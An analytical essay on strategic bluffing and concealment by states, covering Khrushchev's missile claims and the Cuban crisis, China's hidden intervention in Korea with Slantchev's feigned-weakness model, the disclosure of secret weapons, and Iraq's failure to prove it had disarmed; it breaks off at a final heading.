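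The Western powers accepted the Wall because it did not affect their troops or their access to West Berlin. Soviet intelligence reported that at a Western conference in Paris a week before the Wall went up, the American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, had favoured talks on preserving the status quo. Fear of nuclear war also made the Western powers cautious, but a smaller, honestly described Soviet arsenal would have caused much of the same fear.

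Khrushchev's promises had also raised expectations among his allies. In November 1960 he had told Ulbricht that Soviet prestige would suffer if he did not sign a treaty in 1961. Ulbricht wanted to go further and force the West out of Berlin, and China was accusing Khrushchev of being soft on the Americans. His claims of superior strength made it harder to explain to these allies why he kept compromising. He still dropped the deadline in October 1961.

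### Why Washington called the bluff

On 21 October 1961, while Soviet leaders were still at their party congress in Moscow, Gilpatric spoke to business executives at Hot Springs, Virginia. He said that after a Soviet surprise attack, the United States would still have at least as much nuclear power as the Soviet Union could have used in the attack. Kennedy and the State Department had approved the text, which Time's *Our Real Strength* called the administration's sternest warning yet.

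The government had been moving towards this for months. Early in the year McNamara had told reporters informally that he could find no missile gap, which embarrassed the White House. Gilpatric afterwards told the broadcaster WGBH that officials had later begun to "get the word out" about American superiority. They were especially anxious not to look weak after the Bay of Pigs, the failed landing in Cuba by American-backed exiles in April 1961.

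In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986), Gilpatric gave two purposes for the speech. The administration wanted to convince Khrushchev that it would meet any threat to Berlin. It also wanted its European allies to spend more on conventional forces, so that NATO would not have to answer every attack with nuclear weapons. Bundy wrote parts of the speech, and Rusk made changes. Gilpatric then travelled to Europe, where he found it easier to talk with the British, Italian and West German defence ministers because he could discuss the figures openly. He did not claim to know what effect the speech had on Khrushchev.

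Khrushchev had already given up his Berlin deadline when the congress opened on 17 October, so the speech cannot explain that decision. He may have known by then that his bluff was failing, since Alsop had reported the lower American estimate in September. But Zubok thinks Kennedy's July speech and the break with China influenced him more.

Soviet leaders did not admit that Gilpatric was right. The defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, accused the United States of threatening his country and preparing a surprise nuclear attack. On 30 October the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb ever tested, though Khrushchev had announced the test before Gilpatric spoke.

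Malinovsky's accusation was propaganda, but the fear behind it was reasonable. Khrushchev had always known how few ICBMs he had, and now he knew that the Americans knew too. The photographs that had disproved the missile gap also showed the Americans where his launchers were, and so few launchers might not survive an American first strike.

### Did the exposure lead to Cuba?

Seven months later, Khrushchev proposed secretly putting nuclear missiles in Cuba, whose leader, Fidel Castro, had allied himself with the Soviet Union. The Presidium, the Communist Party's ruling body, took two meetings and four days to approve the proposal, according to *Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Presidium Protocol* (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1962). Khrushchev, who had exaggerated his missile strength over Berlin, now hid real missiles in Cuba and hoped to present Kennedy with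 a fait accompli.

There is a good case that the exposure of his false claims pushed Khrushchev into putting missiles in Cuba. The Soviet Union had only 38 ICBM launchers in mid-1962, but it had plenty of medium-range missiles, which could reach the United States from Cuba. Khrushchev later said he had withdrawn 40 rockets from the island. By that count, the Cuban missiles would have roughly doubled the land-based missiles he could fire at the United States, without the wait for new ICBMs.

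The timing fits too. According to JFK: The Last Speech, a website that summarises Serhii Plokhy's history of the crisis, Khrushchev announced a deliberately high-risk policy to the Presidium in January 1962, less than three months after the Hot Springs speech. The Cuban missiles became part of that policy.

Khrushchev said that he wanted to protect Cuba. He had good reason to expect another invasion after the Bay of Pigs, and Soviet conventional forces could not have defeated an American attack so far from home. Missiles aimed at American cities might have deterred an invasion. This explanation accounts for why he put the missiles in Cuba and why he was willing to remove them in return for an American promise not to invade. Notes of the first Presidium meeting, which Fursenko and Naftali used in their later work, describe the plan as help for Cuba but also as an "offensive policy".

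Khrushchev's behaviour during the crisis suggests that he wanted more than Cuba's safety. On 22 October, Kennedy announced that he had discovered the missiles, and imposed a naval blockade. The New York Review of Books, citing Fursenko and Naftali's *One Hell of a Gamble*, describes Khrushchev as "thoroughly chastened". The CIA (1964) dates his implied retreat to 26 October. Yet he then increased his demands, insisting that the United States give up its bases in Turkey and Pakistan, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive. He dropped the demand about Pakistan, and on 28 October he agreed to dismantle the missiles. According to the National Security Archive, he received the promise not to invade Cuba and a secret undertaking to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

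Khrushchev's demand that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey suggests that he cared about more than protecting Cuba. If that had been his only aim, he would have had little reason to risk the American promise not to invade by asking for something else. But the demand doesn't prove that he had sent the missiles to Cuba to improve the nuclear balance, since he may simply have seen a chance to get more.

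Some writers have suggested that Khrushchev's real aim in Cuba was to reopen the Berlin question. Gilpatric, in WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, thought the missiles there would have greatly complicated American policy on Berlin and NATO, though he did not regard them as a major strategic move. Zubok disagrees that Berlin was the goal. Khrushchev sharply refused when a Soviet diplomat suggested putting pressure on Berlin during the Cuban crisis.

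Khrushchev probably acted in Cuba because it was in danger, and chose such a risky form of help because of the missile balance. The effect of the Gilpatric speech is harder to judge, since he would have been behind in ICBMs without it and the Bay of Pigs had endangered Castro six months earlier. But Khrushchev had been able to use Americans' belief in a missile gap in place of missiles, and once they stopped believing in it, he needed real ones quickly.

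### Did the claims deter or provoke?

Khrushchev's claims may have protected the Soviet Union when it was most vulnerable. If American leaders had known how few missiles he had, they might have pressed him harder or even attacked. A CIA study of Soviet strategy concluded that Moscow also used the claims, which cost little, to make up for not rushing to build bombers and ICBMs. This let Moscow wait for a better missile than the SS-6.

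American restraint does not seem to have depended on Khrushchev's bluff. The United States did not attack in the early 1950s, when it was further ahead and Khrushchev was making no missile claims, or after September 1961, when it learned how weak the Soviet ICBM force was. Instead, it gave a speech, left the Berlin Wall standing and kept talking to Gromyko. Soviet bombers and the medium-range missiles aimed at Europe were enough to make war terrible. Khrushchev could also have waited for a better missile without boasting, because secrecy alone would have kept the Americans unsure.

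The harm Khrushchev's claims did him is easier to see than the benefit. They helped speed up American missile programmes. Marine Corps University's *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* says that belief in the missile gap also led to the deployment of American missiles in Europe. If so, Khrushchev's boasts helped put in Turkey the missiles he later bargained to remove. Sputnik, a real achievement, also contributed to both the faster programmes and the deployment.

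Khrushchev had less effect on the eventual size of the American missile force. Gilpatric recalled that the Air Force asked for several thousand Minuteman missiles, then 2,000, partly because it feared falling behind the Navy.

Khrushchev kept making missile claims after the Cuban crisis. In January 1963 he told East German workers that he had withdrawn 40 rockets from Cuba but had set up 80, "probably even 120", elsewhere that could strike the United States, according to Real Time 1960s' *Khrushchev Talks Tough*. This was much closer to the truth than his earlier boasts, because the Soviet Union had 91 ICBM launchers by the middle of that year. But by then the United States was building more than ten times as many Minutemen.

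## When does a strong state gain by looking weak?

Unlike Khrushchev, who claimed missiles he did not have, China hid its strength in the autumn of 1950. It wanted to keep American forces away from its border with North Korea, and openly displaying its strength might have stopped them. Instead, it secretly moved more than 300,000 troops across the border. In late November, the American command still thought no more than about 70,000 had crossed.

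A state that feigns weakness loses bargaining power, but it may catch its opponent unprepared if war comes. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev, with China's case in mind, worked out when the possible surprise is worth the lost bargaining power. Governments that develop secret weapons face the same choice in peacetime, but over a longer period.

### China enters the Korean War

North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, and the United States led a United Nations force to defend the South. On 15 September its commander, General Douglas MacArthur, landed troops at Inchon and shattered the North Korean army. American leaders then had to choose between stopping at the 38th parallel, which had divided the two Koreas, and unifying the country by force.

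American leaders decided that the risk of Chinese intervention was small. As Slantchev recounts in *Feigning Weakness* (2010), China had not prepared Beijing for air raids or mobilised its economy. It had not intervened right after Inchon, when doing so made the most military sense. Its warnings came through state-controlled media and a diplomatic channel that the Americans distrusted. At one point China said it would accept South Korean troops north of the parallel as long as the Americans stayed south of it. China had sent no costly signal, so American leaders had some reason to think it was bluffing.

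The Chinese soldiers marched in over winding mountain roads. By day they had to hide every man, animal and piece of equipment. If an aircraft appeared when a unit had to march in daylight, every man had to stop and stay still, and officers could shoot anyone who moved. On 24 November MacArthur launched an offensive with over 440,000 troops, expecting it to bring them "home by Christmas", but a mass Chinese counter-attack broke it.

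Thomas Schelling found it hard to explain why China entered the Korean War in secret. He thought if China had entered early and conspicuously, the UN command might have settled for the territory it already held. Instead, he wrote, China launched a surprise attack, with "stunning tactical advantages but no prospect of deterrence".

China did have strong military reasons to hide. The UN controlled the air, and China had tried hard to get Soviet air cover for its troops. MacArthur had assured President Truman that if the Chinese tried to intervene, "there would be the greatest slaughter". If China had revealed its army, the UN might have bombed it heavily before it reached the front, and the Americans might have sent more forces to meet it. But Slantchev points out that these advantages can't explain the choice by themselves. If China preferred preventing the advance to fighting over it, it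 also had to weigh the chance of deterrence it gave up by hiding.

### A model of feigned weakness

Most models of crisis bargaining fix each side's chance of winning a war in advance, so a strong state in these models always wants its opponent to know it is strong. In Slantchev's model, the chance of winning depends on how well the opponent prepares, which depends on what the opponent believes.

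As in the example based on Baliga and Sjöström's model, the prize is worth 1 and only the state knows whether it is strong or weak. The opponent puts the chance that the state is strong at *p*. This time the state moves first, by demanding a share of the prize. If the opponent accepts, there is peace. If the opponent refuses, it decides whether to arm further, at a cost of *k*, and then there is war.

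Arming lowers the state's chance of winning. For a weak state, the chance falls from *w*ₙ (the opponent does not arm) to *w*ₐ (it does). For a strong state, it falls from *s*ₙ to *s*ₐ. Slantchev assumes that arming is worth its cost only against a strong state, so *k* lies between *w*ₙ − *w*ₐ and *s*ₙ − *s*ₐ. The opponent therefore arms only if it thinks the chance that the state is strong is above a threshold, *q*:

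*q* = [*k* − (*w*ₙ − *w*ₐ)] / [(*s*ₙ − *s*ₐ) − (*w*ₙ − *w*ₐ)]

The opponent arms if it thinks the probability that the state is strong is above a certain threshold. That threshold is what the opponent wastes by arming against a weak state, divided by the sum of that waste and what it gains by arming against a strong one. If the waste is small compared with the gain, a slight suspicion of strength is enough to make the opponent arm.

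A strong state can reveal its strength by making a large demand that no weak state would risk, but the opponent will often refuse and arm. It can instead make the same modest demand as a weak state. The opponent is then less likely to refuse, and if it does, it fights without having armed. In the equilibrium Slantchev focuses on, weak states always make the modest demand and strong states sometimes do.

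Strong states cannot always hide this way when *p* is above *q*. If they did, a modest demand would tell the opponent nothing, and it would arm on its original suspicion. A strong state therefore feigns weakness with probability

(1 − *p*)*q* / [*p*(1 − *q*)]

which leaves the opponent, after a modest demand, exactly at the threshold *q*.

### A worked example

Suppose a weak state wins a war with probability 0.2 if the opponent does not arm and 0.15 if the opponent does. For a strong state, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.7. Arming reduces the opponent's payoff by 0.1, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.05. The opponent initially thinks the state is equally likely to be strong or weak, so *p* is 0.5. The table gives the value of war after these deductions.

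| Value of war | Opponent does not arm | Opponent arms |
|---|---|---|
| To a weak state | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| To a strong state | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| To the opponent, against a weak state | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| To the opponent, against a strong state | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The opponent loses 0.05 by arming against a weak state and gains 0.10 by arming against a strong one. The threshold *q* is therefore 0.05/0.15, or one third, and by the second formula a strong state hides half the time. In 100 such disputes, all 50 weak states and 25 of the 50 strong ones would make the modest demand. A third of modest demands would then come from strong states, which is just low enough to keep the opponent from arming.

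The modest demand is about 0.48, at which the opponent does equally well accepting or fighting unarmed, given a one-in-three chance that the state is strong. The large demand is 0.85, which leaves the opponent 0.15, the same as it would get by arming and fighting a strong state.

A strong state can get 0.65 by fighting even an armed opponent, so it would not ask for 0.48 if it expected the opponent to agree. It asks for so little because the opponent may refuse and fight unprepared, which is worth 0.85 to the strong state. Slantchev describes this as luring the opponent into war. The strong state gains from the trick only if the opponent refuses at least 45 per cent of the time.

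The modest demand cannot be too risky either, or weak states would stop making it and ask for 0.25, which the opponent would always grant. On these numbers, the upper limit on the risk is about 59 per cent, not the 70 per cent that Slantchev's formula gives, because his model also requires that weak states prefer not to bluff. As the modest demand becomes riskier, the large demand must become safer to keep strong states willing to make both. Above the limit, a weak state does better by making the large demand itself, and the equilibrium breaks down. The workable range is therefore about 45 to 59 per cent. If the risk of the modest demand is 50 per cent, the opponent refuses the large demand about 92 per cent of the time, and about 60 per cent of disputes end in war.

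The luring result depends on the details of the model. In a second version, Slantchev lets both sides choose how much effort to put into the war. A strong state still does better when its opponent thinks it is weak, and it still sometimes hides, but he could not construct an equilibrium in which it hides in the hope of a refusal. He suspects this is due to the particular formula he used for the odds of winning. Under some conditions, both versions also have equilibria in which strong states always reveal themselves, so hiding can be a sensible choice but may not be the only one.

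### Why a more valuable surprise makes hiding rarer

Slantchev finds that a strong state hides less often when surprise is worth more to it. Suppose that the opponent's arming would cut the strong state's chance of winning to 0.65 instead of 0.7. Catching the opponent unarmed is now worth 0.25 to the strong state, up from 0.2. But arming has also become more useful to the opponent, which will now arm if it sees a one-in-four chance that it faces a strong state. If one in three modest demands still came from a strong state, the opponent would arm against all of them. Strong states can therefore hide only a third of the time, and the modest demand shrinks from about 0.48 to 0.425.

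An opponent with a lot to lose from surprise takes precautions on weak evidence, so it is hard to fool. Hiding works better against an opponent that finds precautions expensive. If arming cost 0.12 instead of 0.1 in the original example, a strong state would hide seven times out of eight. But if arming cost more than 0.2, the opponent would never arm, and a strong state would gain nothing by hiding.

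It also helps the strong state if the opponent is confident to begin with. If the opponent starts out thinking there is a 40 per cent chance that the state is strong, rather than 50, the strong state hides three-quarters of the time. (One sentence in Slantchev's article is wrong about the direction of this effect, but his formula is clear.) American commanders in the autumn of 1950 were confident and thought little of the Chinese army.

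An opponent that knows strong states may hide their strength can no longer treat the absence of a costly signal as proof of weakness. The deception can also mislead the state that practises it. An opponent that starts taking risks is normally showing strength, but a state that has worked to make its opponent overconfident will attribute the risks to overconfidence and may ignore a real warning.

If public debate prevents elected leaders from hiding their resolve, then in Slantchev's model those unwilling to fight get worse terms than a dictator would, and those willing to fight run a higher risk of war for the same terms. Slantchev does not test this against data. Fearon's work on audience costs implied that elected leaders gain by making more believable threats, but such threats also give the opponent reason to prepare.

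### Was China feigning weakness?

Slantchev's fuller account of 1950, in the book *Military Threats*, makes China look less calculating. Slantchev argues that China's warnings were vague partly because its leader, Mao Zedong, had not decided whether to fight. Mao had good reasons to stay out and did not know how far the Soviet Union would support him. He won over the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership, only on 5 October and ordered mobilisation on 8 October. The next day, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff told MacArthur to continue even if there was evidence of major Chinese units in Korea.

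By then it was probably too late for a warning. American support for unifying Korea had grown quickly after Inchon, and China's failure to act had persuaded Washington that China did not care very much. Slantchev thinks China could have deterred the Americans only between about 15 September and 9 October, by openly sending troops across the Yalu, the border river. Using another of his models, he estimates that announcing a massive intervention would have had a better than 80 per cent chance of success around the time of Inchon, but none in early October. These estimates are rough because he had to judge for himself whether each side's interests and costs were low, moderate or high, and he does not present them as a test of his theory.

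If this chronology is right, Korea is an imperfect example of feigned weakness. China looked undecided until early October because it was still undecided. After that, it had little chance of deterring anyone, so it gave up little by concealing its strength. Slantchev concedes that war may already have been unavoidable by November. But Mao could not be sure of that in October, so he still had to choose between a display of strength that might stop the Americans and a surprise that would help him if they could not be stopped. The model captures that choice well.

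Some historians think there is no puzzle because China wanted the war. Slantchev attributes this view to Chen Jian's *China's Road to the Korean War* (1994), summarizing it as the claim that the Chinese were "spoiling for a fight". A government that wanted to fight would have had good reason to let the Americans advance into a trap instead of warning them off.

Slantchev finds it highly dubious that China preferred war to successful deterrence. He stresses in his book that Mao avoided clear public threats, left himself room to disown the ones he made, and had to persuade a doubtful Politburo. Some of this evidence could support either side, since a leader who wanted the Americans to advance would also have kept his threats vague. The Politburo's doubts show that China's leaders were not united in wanting war, but they are weaker evidence about Mao, who was arguing for intervention. The timing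 is better evidence for Slantchev, because China did not attack soon after Inchon, when it had the best military opportunity, as it probably would have if it had been set on war.

Other writers, including the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow, blame the Americans for dismissing credible warnings. Slantchev replies that the Americans had excellent reasons to doubt China's commitment, because it had not yet committed itself.

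### Revealing secret weapons in peacetime

Mao had a few weeks to decide whether to show his army, but a government with a secret weapon may have years. During that time, a rival that does not know about the weapon may act rashly. In *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken (2020) warns that rivals who discount America's secret capabilities may become confident enough to use force.

In *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), the political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long compare the problem to the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy the world if anyone attacks the country, but has not yet told anyone. They point out that the machine would have worked just as well if the Soviet Union had announced it. Many real secret capabilities would work less well if they were announced. If a country learns how an enemy plans to disable its missiles,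 for instance, it can fix the weakness.

Most scholars had concluded that states rarely have good reason to reveal concealed military capabilities. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that long peacetime rivalries give states more reason to do so. They argue that a state is more likely to reveal a capability if it could replace or duplicate the capability after losing it, or if the rival might be unable to develop a countermeasure.

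Green and Long's main case is the American effort to track Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. In the 1960s the United States was very good at this, but it hid its ability because the Soviet Union could respond by building quieter submarines. The Soviet Union did respond after a spy ring gave the secret away, and Green and Long write that the United States needed years to recover even part of the ability it had lost. American leaders were evidently right to fear exposure, but we can't tell from one case how often governments judge this correctly.

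The United States made the opposite choice in 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a South Korean airliner. It released intercepted Soviet air defence communications to prove that Moscow was lying. This revealed that the Americans could listen in, but they had other ways of gathering intelligence, and changing procedures would have been expensive for the Soviet air defence forces.

Green and Long seem to disagree with Slantchev about what happens when an opponent would find it hard to respond. They argue that this makes it safer to reveal a capability, while he argues that it makes hiding more common, at least until the response becomes too expensive to be worthwhile. The difference comes from what the opponent needs to know. Slantchev's opponent can prepare on a general suspicion that the state is strong, and the more preparing costs, the more suspicion it will tolerate before it does so.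 But a navy trying to escape detection has to know something about how its enemy is finding its submarines. If the navy could do little with that knowledge, the enemy loses little by revealing it.

One of Holmes's criticisms of Green and Long's article, in *Article Review 145* (2020), is that a government does not have to choose between revealing and hiding. It could show that it can hit ships at a certain distance, for example, while keeping the missile's technical details secret. Green and Long had made much the same point in 2017. They describe how, in the 1980s, the United States apparently let the Soviet Union learn that its stealth aircraft worked while feeding it false information about how they worked. In 1988 the CIA knew of no Soviet system for countering the aircraft. The claim about false information comes from one of the people who ran the deception, so it needs some caution.

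Holmes also argues that secrecy has a military drawback that Green and Long overlook. Crews who never practise with a weapon in realistic conditions are likely to use it badly, and the weapon may not work. This weakens the case for hiding a weapon even if war is certain. He adds that the article draws too few lessons for the present, when Russia, China and North Korea are all developing submarines that carry nuclear weapons. A later exchange in the same journal, *Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), discusses another danger, the spread of the technology.

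A strong state can also look weak without meaning to. Holmes recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's observation that Soviet warships in the Cold War looked more formidable than American ones, though the American ships were better. The Soviet ships carried their missiles, guns and antennae on deck in plain view, while the American ships kept their missiles inside the hull. Such appearances can influence allies and rivals in peacetime, when nobody can test the ships in battle.

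Mahnken suggests that a government can also reveal a weapon to make a rival waste money. It could publicise an abandoned project, or hint at a breakthrough that never happened, and let the rival pay for defences against it. He advises considering how much the rival cares about the capability, how its bureaucracy will react, how quickly and cheaply it can respond, and how soon the government itself can develop something better. A rival that responds efficiently may end up with the advantage.

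These calculations assume that someone in government knows everything there is to reveal. Green and Long report that very few American officials know all of their country's secret capabilities, and those who do are usually too busy to think about them together. Even in classified war games, many players do not have access to all the secret programmes. One organiser said that such weapons appear in the games as "magic pixie dust", and players have to trust that they exist and work.

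## What happens when a state cannot prove that it is weak?

China achieved surprise in 1950 by hiding an army. After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq needed to convince other governments that it no longer had banned weapons, but its earlier concealment made this very difficult.

UN Security Council Resolution 687, which set the terms of the cease-fire, required Iraq to give up its programmes for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, usually called weapons of mass destruction (WMD), and any missile that could fly more than 150 kilometres. Iraq destroyed almost all of its banned weapons in 1991, but it did much of this secretly and kept no proper records. For most of the next twelve years its leader, Saddam Hussein, tried to dispel the resulting suspicion and get the accompanying sanctions lifted. The United States invaded in March 2003 and found no stockpiles.

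### What Iraq hid and what it destroyed

The Security Council cut off most of Iraq's trade after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. Resolution 687 allowed the Council to lift these sanctions once Iraq had disarmed, but did not require it to. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has studied captured Iraqi records and the private papers of Iraqi scientists. In a lecture, Braut-Hegghammer (2023) explained that several of the governments that would judge Iraq's compliance had just fought a war against it.

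Iraq's weapons scientists advised admitting everything, because the inspectors could go anywhere and the programmes were too big to hide. Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, overruled them and decided that Iraq would declare only what outsiders already knew. Outsiders knew a good deal about its chemical weapons and missiles, which it had used against Iran in the 1980s, but much less about its nuclear and biological work.

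The inspectors soon caught Iraq hiding things. In 1991 a team under David Kay photographed a convoy of 85 trucks carrying equipment usable only in a nuclear weapons programme. Iraq hid other evidence more thoroughly. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a chapter of Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* (2025), describes how Iraq stripped its laboratory for enriching uranium, removed the topsoil and built an exact replica that would show no traces of enriched uranium.

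Meanwhile Saddam had ordered the destruction of the weapons themselves. He and his advisers hoped that inspectors would find nothing, confirm Iraq's false declarations and leave within months. But Iraq also destroyed most of the records that could have proved what it had done, and it sometimes withheld the proof it still had. For example, it hid documents showing that it had used up or destroyed the propellant for its Scud missiles, because they would also have shown that it had secretly made one of the ingredients.

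### The defection of 1995

In May 1995, Saddam and his advisers discussed how much to admit about biological weapons. Kamil wanted to account for the missing material without revealing that Iraq had put biological agents into warheads. In July, Iraq admitted to a biological weapons programme but denied having made usable weapons.

Kamil fled to Jordan on 7 August 1995 and began talking to UN inspectors and American intelligence officers. Iraqi officials quickly listed what he knew and admitted all of it. To make him take the blame, they packed documents, computer disks and leftover parts into boxes, locked them in a henhouse on his chicken farm and hinted that the inspectors should look there. A CIA review in 2004 concluded that this had been a real attempt to admit the truth while saving face, and that large-scale concealment ended in 1995.

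From Iraq's admissions, the inspectors learned that it had hidden a bigger biological weapons effort than they had suspected. In November the deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, told Saddam that the UN now had proof that Iraq had produced 200 biological bombs. He said Iraq had to prove it had destroyed them. War on the Rocks' *The Icarus Trap* notes that the admissions only strengthened the belief that Iraq had more to hide.

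Iraq's skill at hiding things also made a failed search less reassuring. Suppose an inspector thinks there is an even chance that Iraq still has weapons. If a search would miss hidden weapons 20 per cent of the time, finding nothing should lower that estimate to about 17 per cent. If it would miss them 80 per cent of the time, finding nothing should lower it only to about 44 per cent. After 1995 American analysts had good reason to think they were in the second situation, and they treated the lack of direct evidence as roughly what they would expect if Iraq were hiding weapons.

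### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group (2004), whose work was directed by CIA adviser Charles Duelfer, searched the country and questioned captured officials. People often call its work the Duelfer report. Arms Control Today's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims* reports his testimony to the Senate that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles and ended its nuclear programme after the 1991 war.

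| Programme | What Iraq concealed | What the Survey Group concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Uranium enrichment and weapon design | Ended in 1991, with no evidence of a restart |
| Biological | The whole programme until 1995 | The UN destroyed the last production plant in 1996, and Iraq did not restart the programme |
| Chemical | Part of the stockpile | Iraq destroyed the undeclared stockpile in 1991; only a few old munitions remained |
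| Missiles | Some Scud-type missiles and parts | No evidence that Iraq kept any after 1991, but it later designed new missiles that would have broken the range limit |

The report's chapter *Regime Strategic Intent* concludes that Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons once sanctions had ended, mainly because of Iran. He had no written plan for this, and the investigators relied heavily on what his captured lieutenants said they had understood him to want. They warned that many of these prisoners feared prosecution, and that some blamed people who were dead or had fled.

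### Deterrence by doubt

According to RFE/RL, the Survey Group also found that Saddam had kept others guessing about his weapons, chiefly to deter Iran. He had enemies at home too, and they or the Iranians might have attacked if they had known for certain that he had no chemical weapons.

In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, Baliga and Sjöström (2008) worked out when such a policy makes sense. In their model, a big power faces a small one that may have built advanced weapons. The small power can let in inspectors, who never make mistakes. The big power may be a dove, which will not attack an unarmed state; a hawk, which attacks whether or not the state is armed; or an opportunist, which attacks only if it thinks the state is probably unarmed.

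For example, suppose the potential attacker has a 40 per cent chance of being a dove, 40 per cent of being an opportunist and 20 per cent of being a hawk. If attacked, the small power loses 10 if it is unarmed and 6 if it is armed. If inspectors reveal everything, an unarmed state has a 60 per cent chance of being attacked and an expected loss of 6. Only a hawk would attack an armed state, so its chance of being attacked is 20 per cent and its expected loss is 1.2. If a weapons programme succeeds half the time, it is worth half the difference, or 2.4.

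Without inspections, the big power can't see the weapons, so having them reduces the damage from an attack but does not change the chance of one. If doubt deters half of the opportunists, the chance of attack is 40 per cent and the programme is worth 0.5 × 0.4 × 4, or 0.8. A state that could build the weapons for 0.8 would certainly do so if inspectors were going to reveal the result, but under ambiguity it would only break even and might not build them. Forced inspections can therefore encourage a weak state to arm.

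Doubt deters opportunists only if some small powers in this position do build weapons. If none did, opportunists would know it and attack. Those that build weapons may still hide them, because revealing them could make the big power think the government is reckless and might share them with terrorists. Because of this ambiguity, some opportunists will mistakenly attack a state that is armed.

The model fits Iran better than it fits the United States. An Iranian government looking for an opening would have been an opportunist. But the American case for war in 2003 was that Iraq was armed, so doubt about Iraq's weapons made an attack more likely. Baliga and Sjöström briefly consider such an opponent, a "tough dove" that would leave an unarmed state alone but attack one with dangerous weapons. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* later modeled a state with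 two adversaries, one tempted by weakness and the other provoked by growing strength. A state facing both cannot reassure the second without encouraging the first.

### The cheater's dilemma

The second explanation is that Iraq did try to convince the world it had disarmed, but its earlier lies made this difficult. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, argues that continued denial would keep the sanctions in place, but further admissions would also make governments less willing to lift them by confirming that Iraq had lied.

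Iraq also found it hard to admit small secrets, for the same reason. *Harrer on Iraqi WMD*, a blog post quoting Gudrun Harrer's book on the subject, gives the example of a filament-winding machine that Iraq had never declared. The inspectors seemed to have forgotten about it, and admitting to it would only have made them ask what else was missing from Iraq's declarations.

Saddam's government also had trouble carrying out his orders. Braut-Hegghammer found that when Saddam eventually decided to give inspectors everything they asked for, ministers spent hours pleading with their own staff to cooperate. Some employees hid centrifuge designs and other valuable documents in their gardens, hoping to sell them or waiting for the regime to fall. Others feared that a new disclosure would anger Saddam even if he had authorised it. Some of his senior officials did not believe him when he said that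 Iraq had no weapons.

Pauly thinks this account puts too much blame on Iraqi mismanagement. Iraq also had little reason to expect a reward for cooperating. In August 1991 Saddam complained to his advisers that he had given up his missiles and his chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and received "not even a piece of bread" in return. He later said his choice was between sanctions with inspectors and sanctions without them. In August 1998 Iraq announced that it would stop cooperating with inspectors.

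### Which explanation fits the evidence?

Saddam's obstruction could fit either explanation, so we have to separate them by how much Iraq disclosed, when, and what its leaders said in private. The best test is Kamil's defection in August 1995. Iran was no less of a threat that month than in July, so a policy of keeping Iran guessing gave Iraq no new reason to open up. But the defection meant that the UN was about to learn Iraq's secrets anyway. Iraq then released far more information, as the second explanation predicts.

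The recordings of Saddam's meetings support the same conclusion. In the ones Pauly quotes, Saddam and his ministers discuss how to end the sanctions and what the inspectors already know. Pauly finds no new evidence in the records that they were trying to deter Iran or enemies at home.

Some evidence, however, suggests that Saddam wanted to preserve doubt about his weapons. Baliga and Sjöström cite an account, based on research into the Iraqi side of the war, in which he told his inner circle that he had no WMD but "flatly rejected" a suggestion to remove all doubt, because he thought it would invite an attack. Duelfer likewise said Saddam wanted the world to think he had more than he did, according to PBS (2004). Duelfer's investigators also found that many senior Iraqi officers were unsure until late 2002 whether their country had such weapons. That could mean Saddam was bluffing his own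 army, but one would also expect such uncertainty if a government destroyed weapons in secret and kept few records.

The report's conclusions about Iran support the first explanation less than they seem to. Fear of Iran gave Saddam a good reason to want weapons again once sanctions ended, but that does not show he obstructed inspectors to make Iran think he still had them. He also publicly denied having any weapons, which would be odd if he was trying to frighten Iran.

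The cheater's dilemma explains Iraq's conduct in the 1990s better. Saddam may still have seen some advantage in the remaining doubt, which would have made him less eager to remove it. By late 2002, when he let inspectors back in, even real efforts to comply looked suspicious. *About Those Iraqi WMD*, a summary of research on the Iraqi side from the Middle East Forum, an advocacy group, says that foreign intelligence services intercepted Iraqi orders to remove all traces of the old programmes and took them for another trick.

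### Why inspections were dangerous

Iraq could have had innocent reasons for keeping inspectors out. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that an inspection thorough enough to prove a state is disarmed may also show an enemy how to attack it. If so, a state may refuse inspections even if it has disarmed.

In their model, an arms control deal requires that inspectors be likely enough to catch cheating to deter it, but not learn so much that the other side would do better to attack than to keep the deal.

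Suppose keeping the deal is worth 10 to the state. A secret programme would reduce its payoff by 1 and have a one-in-five chance of success in any period, and success would leave it 40 better off than being caught. Ignoring the small discount for delay, the programme has an expected gain of 0.2 × 40 − 1, or 7. To deter it, the chance of losing the deal must be at least 70 per cent. The other side will find out if the programme succeeds, which provides 20 percentage points of that chance. Inspectors must provide the other 50 by catching 62.5 per cent of the programmes that have not yet succeeded. If inspections that thorough would also make an attack attractive, no level of inspection is acceptable to both sides.

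Iraq was an extreme case. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes, was also responsible for keeping him alive. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams and reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Coe and Vaynman report that nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites connected to Saddam's security. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

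Coe and Vaynman go too far when they conclude that, without this danger, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections and the war would not have happened. Iraq also obstructed inspectors to hide its past programmes, and letting them into its palaces would not have restored the records it destroyed in 1991. But inspectors with permanent access to every site might have shown that Iraq was not making new weapons, even if they could never account for all the old ones.

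### Would Washington have gone to war anyway?

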